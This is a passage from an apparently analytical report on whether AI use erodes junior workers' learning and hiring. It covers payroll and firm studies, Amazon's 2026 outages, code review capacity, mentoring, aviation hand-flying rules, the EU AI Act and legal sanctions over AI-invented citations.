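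A one-hour experiment can't show whether small losses in learning add up or fade over time. A junior who understands one library half as well will find the next one harder and may hand more of it to the AI, so the losses might add up. But they might fade if a programmer who learned little about the Trio library in her first hour learns the rest as soon as her code breaks at work.

AI companies have records that cover much longer periods and millions of people, but the records show what people did with AI and not what they learned. Fan expresses the difference in symbols. K₀ is what a person can do unaided at the start, K₁ is what they can do unaided after a period of using AI, and the change in skill is

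ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

Usage records contain the requests, the answers and some signs of how the person used them, but not K₀ or K₁. Suppose two students ask an AI to explain the same proof. One then writes it out from memory, while the other copies the explanation into her homework. The AI company would have the same record for both.

Researchers have tried to infer more by sorting conversations into types. In Anthropic's data, which Fan describes, the person and the AI worked together in about 57% of conversations, and the person handed the task over in the rest. But the two programmers with the best quiz scores in the Trio experiment also started by having the AI write their code. If they had studied the code silently instead of asking about it, their records would have looked the same as those of the people who scored 39%.

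The records also come mostly from skilled people using expertise they already have. If AI makes their work better and faster, that is very weak evidence about how it affects beginners. Students do make up a large share of users, however. In nearly half of about 575,000 student conversations that Anthropic examined, the student gave an instruction and took the answer with little further discussion. That is a reason to worry about how they are learning, but some may have been checking an answer they had already worked out.

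Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform that sets its own exams. Fan reports that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. The drop could have other causes, since the researchers could not control who used ChatGPT. Without the supervised tests, the platform would have recorded only the rise in scores.

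Fan proposes something similar for general AI assistants. With people's consent, researchers would link their usage records to tests taken without AI, including some given much later and on new kinds of problem. They would also randomly vary whether the AI gave answers, hints, feedback or an assessment of the person's own attempt. An employer could run a small version with its own trainees. To find out whether the trainees were learning to catch AI errors, it would also have to give them AI-written work containing known errors and count how many they found, which none of the learning experiments described here did.

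## Whether AI is reducing junior hiring

In the United States, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen since late 2022 in occupations where AI could do much of the work, but has grown in other occupations. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused, because remote work spread and interest rates rose at about the same time.

### Young workers on American payrolls

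*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks full-time staff at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that employ over 26 million American workers. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. The first version of the study was published in August 2025 and this revision a year later.

They ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI can do, and divided the ranking into five groups. Their main measure of exposure relies on GPT-4's ratings of the tasks in each occupation. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and stock clerks are in the second least exposed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures every month, puts the same number of occupations in each group, so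 the number of workers varies. The most exposed group had 38% of the sample's workers in November 2022.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a 19% gap. If each side had started with 1,000 young workers, the exposed occupations would have ended with 890, which is 19% fewer than the 1,100 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the others.

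A 19% gap therefore doesn't mean that exposed occupations lost 19% of their young workers. In the example, they lost 110 young workers, and the rest of the shortfall comes from growth in other occupations. The gap would also be 19% if exposed employment had not changed and employment elsewhere had grown by 23%.

A graduate who takes a less exposed job because she can't find an exposed one affects the gap twice, since she lowers the number of people in exposed jobs and raises the number in less exposed ones. Suppose 50 people in the example did this. If they had found exposed jobs instead, there would have been 940 people in exposed jobs and 1,050 in less exposed ones, a gap of only 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between exposure groups, but that doesn't cover people whose first job is in a different occupation from the one they wanted.

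Their 2025 headline figure of 13% came from a different measure, a regression that adjusted for shocks to each firm, such as a fall in sales. On the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by 4 points in about a year, not the 6 points suggested by comparing it with the 13% figure. The firm-adjusted estimates still point to a decline, but they became less stable after Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations. That instability matters because the current, simpler measure can't separate the effect of AI from other troubles at firms that employ many young people in exposed jobs.

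Nearly all of the divergence comes from hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young people leave jobs in exposed occupations has fallen at least as much as it has in other occupations, but firms are hiring fewer young people into those exposed occupations. So juniors who already have jobs are mostly keeping them, and those who would have been hired after them are missing out on training.

Employment of experienced workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, about as much as in other occupations. A general slump in the exposed occupations therefore can't explain the gap among young workers.

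Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. Employment of young workers did worse in occupations where people more often handed whole tasks to Claude, but not where they more often worked through tasks with it. The difference was about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in handing over whole tasks. This is some of their best evidence that AI is involved, because interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce the same pattern.

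### How far the payroll data can be trusted

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results "early, descriptive indicators", not estimates of what AI has caused. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen add in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they do not consider this or any other single study definitive.

Their main difficulty is separating the effect of AI from that of education. In one analysis, young employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, which is a different comparison from the one behind the 19% gap. When they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9 points and was barely significant by a lenient standard. In a sample with a shorter history, it shrank from 19 points to 6, which could be due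 to chance.

This may be because something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because graduates make up at most 35% of the workforce in every one of the least exposed occupations, which leaves few good comparisons.

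The gap is also larger in ADP's payroll records than in the government's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the payroll data but by only 2 in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses may explain part of the difference. The two sources differ most in education, health and public administration. They nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, so the payroll data are probably a fair guide to fields such as law, consulting and software.

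### Firms that adopt AI

An exposure score shows what AI could do in a job, but not whether an employer uses it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, 2025) therefore looked for American firms that had begun to adopt generative AI. They searched job adverts for "GenAI integrator" roles, which are jobs implementing generative AI within the firm, and used a language model to discard adverts that merely mentioned the technology. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one such job by March 2025. Only 10,433 of about 281,000 firms qualified, but they had roughly 16% of the jobs in the data.

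Hosseini and Lichtinger then counted each firm's junior and senior staff from LinkedIn profiles. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters as at other firms. It then began to drop at adopters, and after six quarters it had fallen about 9% relative to other firms. As in the payroll data, the main cause of the drop was slower hiring. Senior employment had long been growing faster at adopters and continued to do so.

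A firm that adopts AI may also be growing, struggling or reorganising, so Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors inside each firm. Suppose junior staff at an adopter grow by 1% and senior staff by 10%, while both groups grow by 6% at other firms. Junior growth at the adopter is 9 percentage points lower than senior growth, a gap that a problem affecting the whole firm equally could not have caused. The researchers' actual estimate was a drop of roughly 9% in junior staff relative to seniors, after allowing for separate trends among juniors and seniors in each industry. In another test, they found no evidence that juniors at adopters are unusually sensitive to changes in interest rates.

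Adopters' job adverts are a more direct sign of AI's influence. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in their adverts for juniors, but not in those for seniors.

The 9% applies only to adopters. It amounts to about 1.4% of all junior jobs in the data, if juniors are spread across firms in the same way as other staff and nothing changed at other firms. The true loss would be smaller if other firms hired the juniors whom adopters turned away, and larger if many firms cut junior hiring because of AI without advertising for an integrator.

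In Britain, the economist Bouke Klein Teeselink scored each firm's exposure to AI by averaging the scores of its employees' occupations. He found that firms with high and low scores had followed similar trends until ChatGPT's release. King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025) reports that highly exposed firms then cut employment by 4.5% and junior positions by 5.8%. According to British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*, the 4.5% describes the most exposed firms 18 months after the release, so the average firm presumably cut less.

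Klein Teeselink isolates AI's effect mainly by timing. This is weaker than observing which firms adopted AI, because anything else that hit exposed firms after November 2022 would look the same. The decline also starts suspiciously early. Hosseini and Lichtinger see it begin in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms can have automated much of their junior work. They suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. When Singh (2026) asked Klein Teeselink about his own findings in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, he similarly said they "could all just reflect uncertainty" among firms that don't know whether they will need people in a few years.

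If firms have overestimated AI, junior hiring may recover. Until it does, they lose the same future experts as they would if AI had taken over the work, but without having AI that can do it.

### Remote work

The jobs that AI can do are mostly jobs that people can do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the two. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both lists, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. A study that looks only at AI exposure may therefore be measuring the effect of remote work.

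Apart from AI, remote work gives firms a reason to avoid hiring juniors. A firm hires a trainee partly for what she will be able to do later. A trainee who works from home learns more slowly and takes more of a senior's time to supervise, so she is a worse investment.

Lambert and Schindler tested the two explanations on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The table shows how many percentage points the junior share of new hires fell for each standard deviation of exposure, in their analysis by state or region and occupation.

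| | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI exposure | −1.34 | −0.41 |

When the calculation includes both AI and remote work, most of the apparent effect of AI disappears, while the effect of remote work hardly changes. Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later moved away from juniors by about a percentage point more than similar firms that had not. Remote work could be a problem for Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison too. If the firms that adopt AI also have more remote staff, and remote work harms juniors more than seniors, comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm would not remove the effect of remote work.

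Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, but the 18-point difference between the most and least exposed occupations shrank only to 15. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They think the results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler took hires from online CVs and used a commercial provider's seniority labels, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ages from payroll records. Ages are less likely to be wrong than seniority labels, but using them to identify juniors leaves out people such as a 35-year-old who has just changed careers.

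Some jobs, such as bank teller and receptionist, have high AI exposure but can't be done from home, which helps separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among jobs that can't be done from home, employment of young workers grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, which remote work cannot explain. Remote work also doesn't easily explain why the payroll gap was still widening in 2026, several years after the move to working from home. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, do not rule out large effects of AI.

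If remote work is a large part of the cause, the outlook for training is better, because firms could bring juniors and seniors into the office on the same days or learn to supervise remote staff better. But the number of future experts would still fall until they did so. Across the four countries, junior hires are 12 to 26% below pre-pandemic levels, while senior hires are 5 to 21% above them.

### Interest rates and over-hiring

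The US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall during those eight months. AI can't have caused that part of the decline. Expensive borrowing makes firms postpone investments, including hiring trainees who will take three years to pay off.

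Higher interest rates explain the start of the decline better than what followed, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their 18-point difference barely changed. However, their measure of sensitivity is based on pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect of rates on office jobs.

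Firms also hired heavily in exposed occupations during the pandemic. Young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, peaked in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, reversed the pandemic rise. The other 17 took relative employment well below its 2018 and 2019 level. Over-hiring therefore explains why the decline looks so large when measured from the peak, but not why it continued after ChatGPT came out. The decline is not confined to technology companies, since leaving them out makes little difference.

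AI is more likely to have caused the later part of the decline than the earlier part. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the broadest set of adjustments, the fall in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably drove the earlier declines. SIEPR points out that by 2024 the models were much better and far more firms were using them.

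### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

Unemployment has risen among recent American graduates, as one might expect if AI were shutting many of them out of work, but it has also risen for other people. The graduate rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR. A 2026 study by Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase among recent graduates relative to others, according to *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026). SIEPR also reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

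These findings are good evidence against mass displacement. They are much weaker evidence that professions are training as many people as before, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop does not count as unemployed. If 80 of 100 aspiring analysts find analyst jobs one year and 70 of 100 do the next, while the number who find other work rises from 15 to 25, unemployment stays at 5% but the profession has lost an eighth of its recruits. The pattern in the payroll data is similar. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, but it shifted towards less exposed occupations.

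Evidence from other countries is less clear. A study of online job adverts in 110 economies, described by Rost and Stephany, found that adverts fell in AI-exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. In Germany, another study found no significant link between AI exposure and the employment of people in their twenties after accounting for remote work and the recession.

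### Managers choosing between AI and a junior

In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers who make hiring decisions at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and in information businesses such as software, media and tax advice. They asked each manager to imagine that the firm had a lasting need for more capacity in entry-level work. Some managers, chosen at random, read that the tasks were standardised and clearly structured, while the others read that the tasks required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. All managers then rated on a five-point scale whether they would use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee.

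Managers were less willing to use AI for the complex tasks, by an average of 0.54 points. The average would fall by the same amount if just over half of them moved one step down the scale. They also considered human oversight more important for these tasks, but only by 0.15 points.

Respondents read randomly assigned descriptions, so the difference must come from the tasks and not the firms. It suggests that managers see AI as a replacement for certain tasks, not for young people as such. But they were answering a one-page questionnaire about an imagined situation, so their answers do not show that AI has replaced anyone.

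If managers do what they said they would, they will give AI the structured work first, and the juniors they still hire will start on the harder tasks. Employers may then ask beginners for more experience. Rost and Stephany cite a study of software jobs in which employers did ask for more experience in the junior jobs they still advertised.

Before they read about the tasks, the managers also said they expected AI to reduce their hiring at both levels over the next two years, with a larger drop for entry-level staff. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would want a larger number of experienced people, partly because someone has to oversee the AI. The managers evidently don't expect oversight to require extra staff, perhaps because they plan to give it to the experts they already have.

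### When a hiring cut becomes a shortage of seniors

Even perfect counts of junior jobs would omit much of what determines whether competent checkers become scarce. They don't show where the missing recruits went. Some may have joined smaller firms in the same profession, where they count as employed juniors but may have weaker mentors, as Ide's model predicts. Others may have left the profession for good. The counts also don't measure what juniors learn, since one who spends two years pasting in AI answers looks the same in payroll data as one who does the work herself.

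We also can't tell from the counts how many juniors a profession needs. A simple calculation gives an idea of the numbers and the delay. Suppose a profession hires 1,000 trainees a year. Half leave within ten years, and the other 500 become seniors and work for another 25 years, so it has 12,500 seniors. Now suppose it permanently cuts hiring by 20%, which is within the range Lambert and Schindler found for the fall in junior hires.

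| Years after the cut | Seniors | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,500 | none |
| 15 | 12,000 | −4% |
| 20 | 11,500 | −8% |
| 35 | 10,000 | −20% |

The number of seniors stays the same for ten years, because everyone who becomes a senior in that time started before the cut. After that, 400 people become seniors each year while 500 retire. If the cut began in 2023, the number of seniors would start to fall in 2033 and would be down 8% by 2043 and the full 20% by 2058. So the healthy employment of experienced workers in 2026 is what we would expect whether or not a shortage was coming.

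A short hiring freeze reduces the number of seniors faster. If the profession hired nobody for three years and then went back to hiring 1,000 people a year, it would be 12% short of seniors after 13 years. The shortage would stay at that level for another 22 years, until the missing recruits would have reached retirement.

The profession could avoid the shortage by keeping more of its trainees. If 62.5% of its 800 annual recruits stayed instead of 50%, it would still produce 500 seniors a year. That would work well if the people who now leave are as good as those who stay. But if firms use those ten years to find out who has good judgement, they would be promoting some people they now let go.

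A shortage could also arrive much sooner if AI creates more work that needs an expert's attention. If the need for seniors grew by 3% a year, the profession would need a third more of them after ten years, before the hiring cut had reduced their number. But if machines took over much of the checking, the profession might need fewer seniors than it has now, and the cut would do little harm.

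## What organisations do about review and training

A firm that expected to run short of people who can check AI work well would presumably protect its experts' reviewing time and keep training juniors, even if neither brought a benefit this year. Few firms have published enough to show whether they do this. The best records come from software, where every change is logged, and the best-known case is Amazon's.

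### Amazon's outages of March 2026

Four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week in early March. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the worst lasted six hours and stopped customers from checking out. Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the incidents at their weekly operations meeting on 10 March. Amazon and the press disagree about what part AI played.

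Junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon will now need a senior engineer to sign off every AI-assisted change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relies on a Financial Times report. The newspaper obtained an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure. A briefing note also linked a "trend of incidents" partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Roytburg adds that somebody deleted a reference to generative AI from the document before the meeting, and that the Financial Times saw both versions.

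Amazon told Fortune that no such sign-off rule exists (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In a public correction, Amazon said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code.

A separate Business Insider report describes a 90-day "code safety reset". According to NDTV's summary, two people must review each change to about 335 critical systems, and engineers must document the change in an approval tool. The table separates what journalists found in internal documents from what Amazon has said publicly.

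| | Reported from internal documents | Amazon's public account |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role | A factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | One recent incident involved an AI tool, none involved AI-written code |
| Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes | Required for junior and mid-level engineers | No such requirement |
| Two reviewers for critical systems | Required for 90 days | Not mentioned in its correction |
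| Lost orders | 120,000 on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March | No figures in its correction |

The reset and the denial can both be true, because a rule about critical systems is not specifically a rule about AI or junior engineers. The email may also have described a plan that Amazon dropped. Amazon disputes the report of a sign-off rule, so the rule is not an established example of a firm paying for expert review.

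According to Amazon, the AI-related incident began when an AI tool gave an engineer inaccurate advice, which it had inferred from an outdated page on an internal wiki. The engineer followed the advice, and Amazon's systems let the mistake do more damage than they should have. Amazon blames this failure to limit the damage and calls the cause "unrelated to AI". The page could also have misled someone who read it directly, but they would have had a chance to notice that it was old.

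The AI had contributed advice rather than code, so a reviewer looking for faults in AI-written code would have found none. Even a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes would have worked only if the engineer had mentioned the advice. Someone who knew this particular system well might have noticed that it no longer worked as the wiki described. Requiring two reviewers for every critical change would at least not depend on engineers disclosing that they had used AI. But the internal documents reportedly blame the larger outage, on 5 March, on a change that went live without the formal approval process, so reviewers had no chance to catch the mistake.

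Amazon has confirmed one new rule, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which it introduced after an interruption to a cloud billing tool in December 2025. The Financial Times had attributed the interruption to AI, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls.

Amazon will pay for some checking. It loses sales when it has an outage, which gives it a stronger reason to check than Catalini, Hui and Wu expect of firms whose errors mostly hurt other people. But it had laid off about 30,000 corporate staff since October, so the extra reviewing would fall on a smaller workforce.

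### More code than reviewers can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools.

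Output per active developer rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. AI probably caused much of this increase, since developers' output rose when they started using it and kept rising as they used it more. In their strictest comparison, He and colleagues put the gain at about 1.5 times, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

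The company's total output grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The study's review rates, applied to that growth, show roughly how review changed for every 100 pull requests the company used to produce.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
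| Reviewed by an AI | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold, and reviewers approved many of the others without comment. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

Quality showed no sharp drop. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If lax review had let through many changes that broke the product within days, reverts should have become more common. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. In the two weeks after a merge, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

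Flat revert rates are much weaker evidence about damage that takes time to appear. A security hole can sit in a program for years before anyone exploits it, and convoluted code causes trouble only when somebody has to change it. Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting it, which is less likely when fewer people have read the code. And a rate can stay flat while the number of problems grows. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their previous level, bug fixes to 2.6 times and pull requests overall to 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

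This was one enthusiastic company, but other organisations show signs of the same thing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears if each contributor counts equally, so it seems to come from a few people who submit many pull requests. Among the study's "fleet operators", the human review rate fell from about 50% to 40% in projects active throughout, and to below 30% across all projects.

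In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Occasional contributors who used AI got less scrutiny than core members who did, the reverse of the pattern for work done without AI. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five coding agents attracted more comments than human ones did. A study by He and colleagues similarly found about 9% more comments on AI-written pull requests than on others by the same author. Reviewers may therefore examine AI work closely when they review it, but leave too much of it unreviewed.

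Review also trains people. A junior learns something about concurrency when a senior writes "this will fail if two users save at once", but very little from a silent approval. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The number of pull requests per developer also doubled, so developers got much less teaching on each one.

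### Employers that cut or kept junior work

The large accounting firms have explained most clearly in public what they are doing about juniors. PwC's British firm says it has deliberately kept some routine work that it could have automated or sent abroad, according to The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026). Phillippa O'Connor, its chief people officer, wants juniors to learn that accounts which "could look black and white to an AI machine" can involve judgement. The firm had considered cutting more junior jobs, and asked what skills its managers would then have in three to five years.

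O'Connor also said that the skills PwC needs "are not acquirable, you have to build them". If that is true, PwC can't rely on hiring trained people from rivals, but it also has less to fear from poaching, because rivals can't easily use the people it trains. But much of what a trainee auditor learns would be useful at any of PwC's competitors, so poaching may be a bigger risk than the remark implies.

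Although PwC UK has kept some routine work, its recent graduate intakes have been "a couple of hundred" smaller than before, with 60,000 people applying for 2,000 entry-level places. O'Connor attributed the firm's job cuts mainly to the British market. The Irish Times' *Now it’s getting serious* (2026) reports that the recruiters Morgan McKinley blamed AI for cuts in British graduate hiring of 33% at KPMG, 18% at Deloitte, 11% at EY and 6% at PwC. Neither explanation comes with conclusive evidence.

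Realtid's *Konsultbranschen tvärbromsar* cites figures from the Norwegian newspaper Dagens Næringsliv that show steeper falls. Deloitte hired 97 graduates, down from 172 two years earlier, and PwC hired 130 in 2026, down from 190 in 2025. In the United States, PwC is taking on fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists, according to Stan (2026), in *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*. PwC UK's chief executive expects the hiring of young people in professional services to "push back up", according to Harris-Davison (2026), in *PwC chief*. He may be right, but the forecast does not commit the firm to hiring more young people.

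IBM, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States and redesign the jobs around work that AI does badly. Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman of Microsoft have proposed that software firms assign senior engineers to teach beginners on real projects, as hospitals assign experienced nurses to teach new ones. It is too early to know whether either plan will produce people who are better at catching AI errors.

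Venables (2026), in *AI and Challenges in Workforce Development*, compares two unnamed professional services firms that were both giving juniors' work to AI. One knew this might damage its supply of experts but was doing little about it. The other thought the risk was close to existential and had begun new forms of apprenticeship. Venables expects the first to have a severe gap in three to five years. The comparison covers only two firms he happened to meet, but it shows that firms facing much the same incentives can behave quite differently.

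No employer mentioned here has published a test of whether its trainees, with or without the new programme, can catch AI errors. Such a test would take only a few days of a senior's time. Firms record applicants, hires and hours of training because those are easier to count.

### Mentors who became checkers

The most detailed account of teaching novices now that AI is available is *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of Google Summer of Code. The programme pays newcomers to work on open-source software under volunteer mentors, and some newcomers later become mentors themselves. The study draws on the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and on interviews with 15 mentors and administrators. Three of the researchers work for Google.

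Mentors used to judge what a newcomer understood by the work they submitted, but this no longer works well. One mentor chose an applicant with a good proposal, then found that the applicant could not use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer. One contributor said they could submit nothing more until their AI allowance renewed.

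The mentors responded by using teaching time to do more checking. One estimated that when a contributor disclosed AI use, the extra tests added 20 to 30% to review time. For a mentor who spends six of ten weekly hours on review, a 25% increase would cut the time left for everything else from four hours to two and a half. One organisation left the programme because it could not keep up.

AI also saved mentors some time by giving newcomers immediate comments on their code and summarising discussions, and one mentor doubted that he could have managed without it. One mentor thought AI reviews were better than human ones at spotting subtle bugs, while another found that they caught syntax errors but missed mistakes in logic specific to the program's subject.

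The organisations also tried different rules for AI-written code. Xing and colleagues found that banning it, or requiring contributors to disclose it, leaves mentors trying to establish who wrote something, which is close to impossible. A rule that contributors must be able to explain their code is much easier to enforce. The mentor asks the newcomer to justify a choice and describe how they tested it, which both assesses and teaches them. The conversation has to be live, because otherwise the answers may also come from an AI. Some organisations now ask applicants to share their screens and write code while a mentor watches.

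Nobody measured whether newcomers learned more under one rule than another. Xing and colleagues did not interview any newcomers, so the evidence about their learning is only what mentors believed. Volunteers can also quit more easily than a firm's senior staff. But a law firm or bank could use the same rule, and it is consistent with the learning experiments, in which people who asked AI to explain things tended to learn more than those who took its answers.

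### Pilots who must fly by hand

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because autopilots fly most of a modern flight but the crew must be able to take over. US rules require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Since 2019, the rules have also required airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals by hand, cope without a reliable airspeed reading and recover from stalls. European airlines normally test their pilots every six months.

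Much of the compulsory practice takes place in simulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has encouraged hand-flying on ordinary flights since 2013 but has not set a general quota. In 2016 the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a good way to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

The rules probably help, but nobody has run a trial in which some airlines drop them. Stephen Casner and colleagues produced the most relevant evidence in 2014, when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map and recognising that an instrument had failed. The skills that had faded most were therefore the ones closest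 to a checker's work. A firm that copied the airlines by making staff write the occasional memo without AI might preserve their drafting skills but not their ability to catch errors.

Piloting is also far easier to test than professional judgement. An examiner can fail an engine in the simulator at any moment, knows what the pilot should do, and can measure how far the aircraft strays off course. The result is clear within minutes, and everyone who flies that type of aircraft can take the same test. A tax adviser's cases vary, experts may disagree about the right answer, and a mistake may surface only in an audit four years later. Testing her means paying other experts to write realistic cases and mark the answers.

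Airlines also benefit from having rules that bind all of them, so none can undercut its rivals by skipping simulator sessions. A consulting firm that sets aside a day a week for unaided work has to compete with firms that don't.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to have it overseen by people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". The system's provider must design it so that those people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. For most uses of AI to identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

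These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act does not say how much anyone has to know. An employer could argue that a two-hour course on the software makes a recruiter competent, and a regulator could reply that she must be able to judge candidates without the software. Until regulators or courts settle that, the law gives firms more reason to train people to use the tool than to develop their domain expertise. The Act also leaves out most of the work discussed in this report, because AI systems used to write consultants' reports, ordinary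 software or a private law firm's briefs are not usually classed as high-risk.

A lawyer who signs a court filing is already professionally liable for it, whoever or whatever drafted it. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California case in 2025, a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its invented citations into a brief. A retired judge appointed by the court read the brief and found some of the citations persuasive until he tried to look them up. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. In an English case the same year, a solicitor relied on legal research by his client, and 18 of the 45 authorities he cited did not exist.

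Fines may be too small to change much. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama federal judge decided that fines had not worked and instead removed three lawyers from the case. One had added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's draft, and another, the head of the practice group, had not checked them. The decision comes closer to addressing the concern about who will check AI output, because it punished a failure to supervise as well as the original mistake.

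Still, judges keep finding invented citations, partly because many more lawyers now use AI. Nobody knows how many lawyers check more carefully because of the sanctions.

Sanctions also give firms a good reason to pay somebody to look up citations, which takes little expertise, and much less reason to pay a lawyer with twenty years' experience to judge the argument. An opponent can prove in five minutes that a case does not exist, so the lawyer who cited it is easy to punish. A brief that cites real cases and misses the best argument may lose, but it will rarely lead to a sanction.

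### Who could pay for training

If no single firm will pay to train people whom its rivals can hire, a government could make firms share the cost through a levy. The levy taxes every large employer and gives the money back for training, so a firm that hires workers trained elsewhere has paid something towards their training.

Britain introduced an apprenticeship levy in April 2017, at 0.5% of an employer's pay bill above £3 million. In England, the number of people starting apprenticeships fell from 494,900 in the last academic year before the change to 375,800 in the next, and was 339,600 in 2023–24. The government had also tightened the rules on length and quality, so some of the lost apprenticeships may have been poor ones. But employers spent more of the levy money on higher-level courses and on staff they already had, because training an experienced manager was often the easiest way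 to recover what they had paid.

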